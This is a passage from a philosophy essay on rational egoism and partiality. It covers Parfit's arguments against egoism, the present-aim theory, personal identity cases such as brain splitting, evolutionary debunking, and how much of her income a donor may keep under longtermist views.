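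Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, finds this objection convincing and considers it Parfit's best. He also reports Parfit's later remark that it "hardly deserves the name" of an argument, since it only asks readers to consult their intuitions. But the objection only has to show that one sacrifice is rational, because rational egoism allows no exceptions. Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, similarly argues that egoism cannot be the whole of ethics if some ethical reasons are not egoistic.

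The example shows only that a generous person can be rational. A selfish man who let the others die might be rational too.

### Who benefits, and when

Parfit's other main argument is that rational egoism is an unstable position between two more consistent ones. Suppose someone asks the thirty-year-old to give $1,000 to protect strangers and to put another $1,000 into her pension. As a rational egoist, she refuses to give but agrees to save.

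Someone who cares only about herself might ask, in her defence, why she should give up her own happiness for someone else's. She is assuming that one person can have a reason to act that others don't. Her pain, for example, gives her a reason to act that it need not give anyone else.

On the present-aim theory, people have most reason to do whatever best fulfils their present aims, as long as those aims aren't irrational. A supporter of this theory then asks the self-interested person why she should pay for the pension if she doesn't now care about her comfort at seventy. She has just said that a reason can belong to one person and not to another. Every decision belongs to a particular time as well as a particular person, so it seems that a reason can equally belong to her at one time and not at another.

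If she answers that comfort will be just as pleasant at seventy, she faces the same difficulty as with Proximus's pains, since a stranger's comfort is just as pleasant too. Any answer she gives to either the moralist or the present-aim theorist seems to help the other. She needs an argument for why it matters who benefits but not when.

| View | May she favour herself over others? | May she favour her present aims over her later ones? |
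|---|---|---|
| Impartial benevolence | No | No |
| Rational egoism | Yes | No |
| Present-aim theory | Yes | Yes |

Sidgwick had raised the same difficulty, asking why anyone should give up a present pleasure for a greater one later, or care more about her own future feelings than about other people's. Parfit suggests that he did not pursue it because he confused the present-aim theory with the absurd view that only a person's present experience matters. The two views differ in the case of a woman whose agony will end for good if she endures it for one more minute. She can also press a button that stops it now but brings it back within a few minutes for fifty years. If only her present experience mattered, she should press the button. Under the present-aim theory, she should not, provided that she now cares about the fifty years.

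A present-aim theory that accepted any aim would still be too permissive. Chappell repeats Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose a painful operation on a Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday, though he knows he will regret it, and most people would call that crazy. Parfit's preferred version of the theory therefore counts some desires as irrational. It can even require a person to care equally about every part of her life, but it doesn't require her to put this concern before everything else.

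A selfish person can still defend her selfishness against the argument by making a weaker claim. If all she wants is a comfortable life from now on, then under the present-aim theory she should pursue one, just as she should under egoism. But she can no longer say that everyone has most reason to put themselves first, so she has no grounds for calling Parfit's hero irrational.

### The egoist's replies

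One reply is that the force of a reason extends over time. The thirty-year-old will have a reason to want money when she is seventy, so she has a reason to provide it now. To test this, Parfit imagines that for fifty years his strongest desires are to see Venice saved and to help save it, until a new passion takes over and he stops caring about the city. Suppose that his good consists in the fulfilment of his desires, whenever he has them. Fifty years of wanting to save Venice may then outweigh everything he will want in the few years he has left. If so, he should keep paying to save it, though he no longer cares about Venice and never will again. Few egoists would accept that. But if he may ignore a desire because it is past, then the force of a reason can depend on when he has the desire, which undermines the reply.

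Egoists who think that only pleasure is good can avoid this problem, because nothing they do now will make their past more pleasant. They still have to explain why it matters who feels a pleasure but not when they feel it.

Adams doubts that egoists need to explain why the difference between persons matters in a way that the difference between times does not. People who find egoism plausible already think that it does. Parfit likewise gives no argument for his view that pain matters in a way that the smell of eucalyptus does not. Adams is right that justification has to stop somewhere. But if egoism rests only on its intuitive appeal, Parfit's hero is a serious problem for it, because most people intuitively think he acts rationally.

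Adams also argues that egoism undermines itself. According to egoism, the most rational people never knowingly do what is worse for themselves. But having this character is often bad for them, because others notice it and trust them less, and because they miss the happiness that comes from caring deeply about friends or work. Adams quotes the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler: "that character we call selfish is not the most promising for happiness". So egoism implies that many people should try to become what it considers less rational.

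Parfit accepted this but denied that it was a failure, because the harm does not come from doing anything egoism recommends. Adams replied that we judge characters as well as acts, and that someone who learns this about egoism may reasonably stop caring about being rational as egoism defines it. His objection gives people a reason not to live by egoism, but it doesn't show that the theory is false, since the truth about what we have reason to do might be discouraging.

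### If there is no deep self

The egoist's most promising answer is that the unity of a life is a deep fact. A woman who draws a pension is the same person who paid into it, and a stranger is not. Sidgwick saw that this answer depends on what a person is. If David Hume was right that the self is only a series of connected feelings, it is not obvious why one part of the series should care more about another part than about a different series.

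Parfit sided with Hume on this point. Cases in which one person divides into two had convinced him that identity is not what matters in survival. He thought someone who agreed could hold either of two views. The Extreme Claim is that she has no reason to be specially concerned about her own future. The philosopher John Perry argued similarly that she has only the same reason to prevent her own future pain as to prevent a stranger's, unless the pain would interfere with her present projects. The Moderate Claim is that the psychological links between her and her later self give her a reason for special concern. Parfit could not refute either claim, so he did not think this argument was enough to defeat egoism.

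Parfit drew the weaker conclusion that a person may care less about her distant future as those links fade. An egoist might object that every part of her future is equally hers. Parfit compares this to a cousin who demands the same inheritance as the dead man's children because he is equally a relative. In one sense he is, but given evolution, so are birds, and nobody would divide the estate on that basis.

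Jacob Ross argues in *Personal identity and the irrelevance of self-interest* that a person cannot rationally give special weight to her self-interest when deciding how to act. Like Parfit, he uses cases in which identity seems to break down, but he aims for a stronger conclusion that rests on fewer assumptions and fits more theories of identity. Noonan (2023) describes a case from an earlier paper by Ross in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*.

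Clive has known nothing but torture and has to choose between two operations. In the first, surgeons keep one half of his brain, chosen by a coin toss, and replace the other half with a duplicate. The patient who wakes up suffers ten more years of torture. In the second, they split his brain and complete each half with a duplicate of the missing one, so that two patients wake up. Another coin toss decides which patient suffers ten more years of torture and which suffers nine.

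If Clive survives the split and can expect the average of the two fates, he should choose it, because his own expected torture falls from ten years to nine and a half. But the split raises the total amount of torture from ten years to nineteen. Ross thinks it obvious that Clive has no important reason to prefer the split. If Ross is right, special concern for his own future would lead Clive to choose badly here. According to Ross, replacing identity with Parfit's psychological links does not remove the problem, because that view has counterintuitive results in similar cases.

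Noonan accepts what Ross says about Parfit's view but thinks another theory avoids the problem. On that theory, if the surgeons split Clive's brain, two people have shared his body all along, and the operation only separates them. Splitting then gives nobody a better life and only adds a second person who suffers, so self-interest is not a reason to choose it. Anyone who accepts this theory must believe that two people can use one mouth for decades without either being able to refer to himself alone. Noonan admits that many philosophers find this problematic, but he thinks the rival theories have problems at least as serious.

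An egoist could also say that a rule for ordinary lives need not cover Clive, since nobody has ever divided. This reply is fair if she offers egoism as practical advice, but weaker if she claims that her own future is important in itself, because Clive's choice is meant to test that claim.

Parfit thought replacing the matter in a person's body made no difference to her reasons for self-concern. Labukt (2025), in *A Philosophical Metabolism Problem*, disagrees. He imagines a demon who will make a replica of you on Mars without harming you. You then choose whether the demon makes you as happy as possible and the replica as miserable as possible, or the reverse. If you had as much reason to care about the replica as about yourself, you could flip a coin. Most people would surely choose happiness for the one on Earth.

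Labukt infers from this that replacing all of someone's matter at once removes her reasons for self-concern. He sees no important difference if the replacement happens one molecule at a time within a tenth of a second, leaves some of the old molecules in place, or takes years, as it does in ordinary metabolism. On the version of this view he finds most plausible, a person's selfish reasons to care about her future become much weaker within months and negligible within years. He admits that this is hard to accept and asks only that philosophers treat it as a serious possibility.

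Anyone who finds the last step impossible to believe can treat that as a reason to reject an earlier step. The disagreement between Parfit and Labukt still counts against the egoist, because she has to explain what connects her to her future self at seventy so closely that it would be irrational to neglect that self.

Losing that connection wouldn't automatically make her an altruist. Perry's view gives her reason to care about her future because it assumes she already has some reason to care about a stranger's pain. If she denied that, she could be left with no reason to care about anyone's future, including her own.

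### The evolutionary argument

De Lazari-Radek and Singer try to resolve Sidgwick's dualism by asking where its two convictions come from. According to a blog commentary, *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (2015), they were responding to the philosopher Sharon Street, who had used evolution to cast doubt on objective ethics. Street worries that natural selection gave us the values that helped our ancestors reproduce, and that those values may have nothing to do with the truth.

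De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that this worry affects egoism much more than impartial benevolence. Natural selection would favour creatures that put themselves and their relatives first, whether or not they had good reason to. So if egoism seems obvious to us, that is weak evidence for it. It is harder to see how selection would produce equal concern for everyone, including strangers who can never return a favour. They conclude that reason supports only impartiality. On this view, the thirty-year-old should give her own comfort no more weight than anyone else's.

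One reply is that the evolutionary argument also undermines benevolence. Evolution explains why we believe that suffering is bad, since animals that didn't mind injury would have died young. If this explanation discredits the belief, benevolence loses much of its point. If it doesn't, perhaps we can also trust the belief that our own suffering gives us special reasons. A defender might answer that we learn how bad pain is by feeling it, and that feeling a pain doesn't teach us that it matters more than another person's. That distinction is reasonable, but the argument then depends mostly on what pain is like and little on evolution.

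Parfit was more cautious about what evolution shows. He thought that people would be specially concerned about their own futures whether or not the concern was justified, because animals without it would have been more likely to die before reproducing. He concluded that the fact that everyone has this concern is no evidence that it is justified, but that its origin doesn't show that it is unjustified either. Hooker also rejects the use of evolution against egoism. Crisp (2025) revisits de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument. He finds egoism more vulnerable than utilitarian reasons once one examines its assumptions about evolution and personal identity, but he recommends a more sceptical method, partly because philosophers disagree.

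Parfit's position seems the most defensible. Evolution explains why "look after yourself first" sounds self-evident, so an egoist who has no other argument for it has a weak case. The evolutionary explanation leaves open whether people may favour themselves to some degree.

### How far may people favour themselves?

Chappell reports that philosophers now overwhelmingly reject rational egoism. According to Labukt, most moral philosophers also believe that people have selfish reasons, and that these can carry significant weight. Both reports can be true, because a person can have a special reason to look after herself without it always being her strongest reason.

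Most people take a similar view of morality. They think a woman may put herself and her children ahead of strangers but may not ignore strangers altogether. It is hard to say how far ahead she may put them. One proposal lets her give her own interests more weight by some fixed factor, such as 100.

Suppose she spends $60,000 a year. If she values her remaining fifty years at $10 million, each year is worth $200,000 to her, so $4,500 of comfort is worth about eight days of her life. The same money saves a child who will live for seventy years, which is about 3,100 times as long. Even if she counts her own interests 100 times as heavily as the child's, she has to give, and to keep giving until a dollar matters about 31 times as much to her as it does now. If a dollar matters twice as much to someone who spends half as much, that point comes when she is living on less than $2,000 a year.

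To justify keeping $54,000, she would have to favour herself over others by a factor of about 2,800. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate for AI safety, about one future life per dollar, the factor would have to be more than twelve million. Favouring herself by a fixed factor therefore does little to justify keeping her money when helping others is cheap.

A limit on her total sacrifice protects her better. She might be morally required to give a tenth of her income and be free to keep the rest. The limit looks arbitrary, since nothing makes a tenth more correct than a fifth. It can't be absolute either. If she has already given her tenth this year and passes a drowning child, she still has to save the child, even if it ruins her clothes. One can defend a limit by saying that a person has her own life to lead and is not simply a means of improving the world. Someone who accepts this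 can still think that most comfortable people give too little.

Longtermism is compatible with such a limit. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) point out in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the standard argument requires only a weighty duty to do good, which other considerations can sometimes outweigh, rather than a duty to do as much good as possible.

### Favouring nearer generations

If people may favour their own children, perhaps they may also favour nearer generations over later ones. Mogensen uses this idea to propose that a generation may care less about its more distant descendants. Schmidt and Barrett list his proposal among the arguments for a small discount rate on later people's well-being, but they consider that rate too low to threaten longtermism.

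Whether it is too low depends on the number. Suppose that humanity survives for a very long time with a steady population.

| Yearly discount on later people's well-being | Share of the future's total weight that lies more than 100 years away |
|---|---|
| 0% | nearly all |
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.7% | 50% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 13% |

At a constant discount rate of 0.1% a year, the far future still outweighs the coming century. But the discount compounds, so people living 10,000 years from now get less than 1/20,000 of their full weight.

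Partiality is a poor justification for such a steep fall in weight. As Riedener points out, our distant descendants are at least as closely related to us as strangers alive today are. Their weight should therefore stop falling once it reaches a stranger's. If a mother may give a stranger a hundredth of the weight she gives her daughter, 100 trillion future people still count for as much as a trillion daughters. The proposal is somewhat stronger when a whole generation decides together, because that generation has no living outsiders to compare its descendants with. But its defenders would still have to explain why a person born in the year 12,000 should count for almost nothing.

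Chappell defends a different compromise about people who may never exist. He thinks we have strong reasons to help those who already exist, and weaker reasons to make the world better by adding good lives to it. If you see a child drowning, deciding to have another baby is no substitute for saving her. He also rejects the view that extra good lives have no value. On that view, it would be fine to sterilize everyone and use up the planet's resources before the last of us died, if this made us happier.

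Weaker reasons can add up. If creating a good life counted only a thousandth as much as saving an existing one, 100 trillion future people would count as much as 100 billion existing ones, about twelve times today's population. Together, they would count for less than everyone now alive only if each counted less than 1/12,500 as much as an existing person. Chappell gives no exact figure, but he thinks we can tell that society neglects the long-term future without knowing the ideal balance.

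He also distinguishes the value of future lives from any duty to create them. A second kidney may be worth a great deal to a patient who needs one, but its owner does not have to give it up. For the same reason, he argues, nobody has a duty to have children, even if the children's lives would be very good.

### What may she keep?

Someone who wants to live comfortably gets a different answer from each of these views.

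| View | What it says about her comfort |
|---|---|
| Rational egoism | She should keep everything, unless giving would make her own life better |
| Present-aim theory | She may keep as much as she now wants to, if her aims are not irrational |
| Sidgwick's dualism | She may reasonably keep everything or give nearly everything |
| Partial morality with a limit | She may keep a protected share and should use the rest for others |
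| Impartial benevolence | She should keep only what she needs in order to go on doing good |

Even impartial benevolence allows a donor some comfort, because if she exhausts herself she will soon earn and give less. But it allows her to rest only so that she can help more, which is far from what most people mean by living well.

Many donors already live in a way that fits the protected share. Gustafsson and Kosonen remark that someone who takes great care over the 10% of her income she gives away has no reason to "be careless with the remaining 90%". They suggest applying the methods of effective altruism to a person's own good, which they call "effective prudentialism". If the thirty-year-old earns $60,000, she might give $6,000 wherever it does most for others, and spend, save or invest the other $54,000 in whatever way is best for her over her whole life.

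Keeping the two budgets apart can prevent mistakes. A gift to AI safety belongs in the $6,000, since it adds almost nothing to her own life expectancy. Exercise and a pension belong in the $54,000, and she does not have to pretend that they help anyone else. She also does not have to feel that every pleasant evening takes money from a child, because she has already decided how much of her income is for others.

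Some decisions can't be divided this way. If she could vote on how long to delay superintelligence, she couldn't cast nine-tenths of her vote for herself. Her right to keep most of her income wouldn't settle how she should vote. A limit on what morality demands means she doesn't have to make large sacrifices for other people, but it doesn't entitle her to put their lives at risk so that she can live longer.
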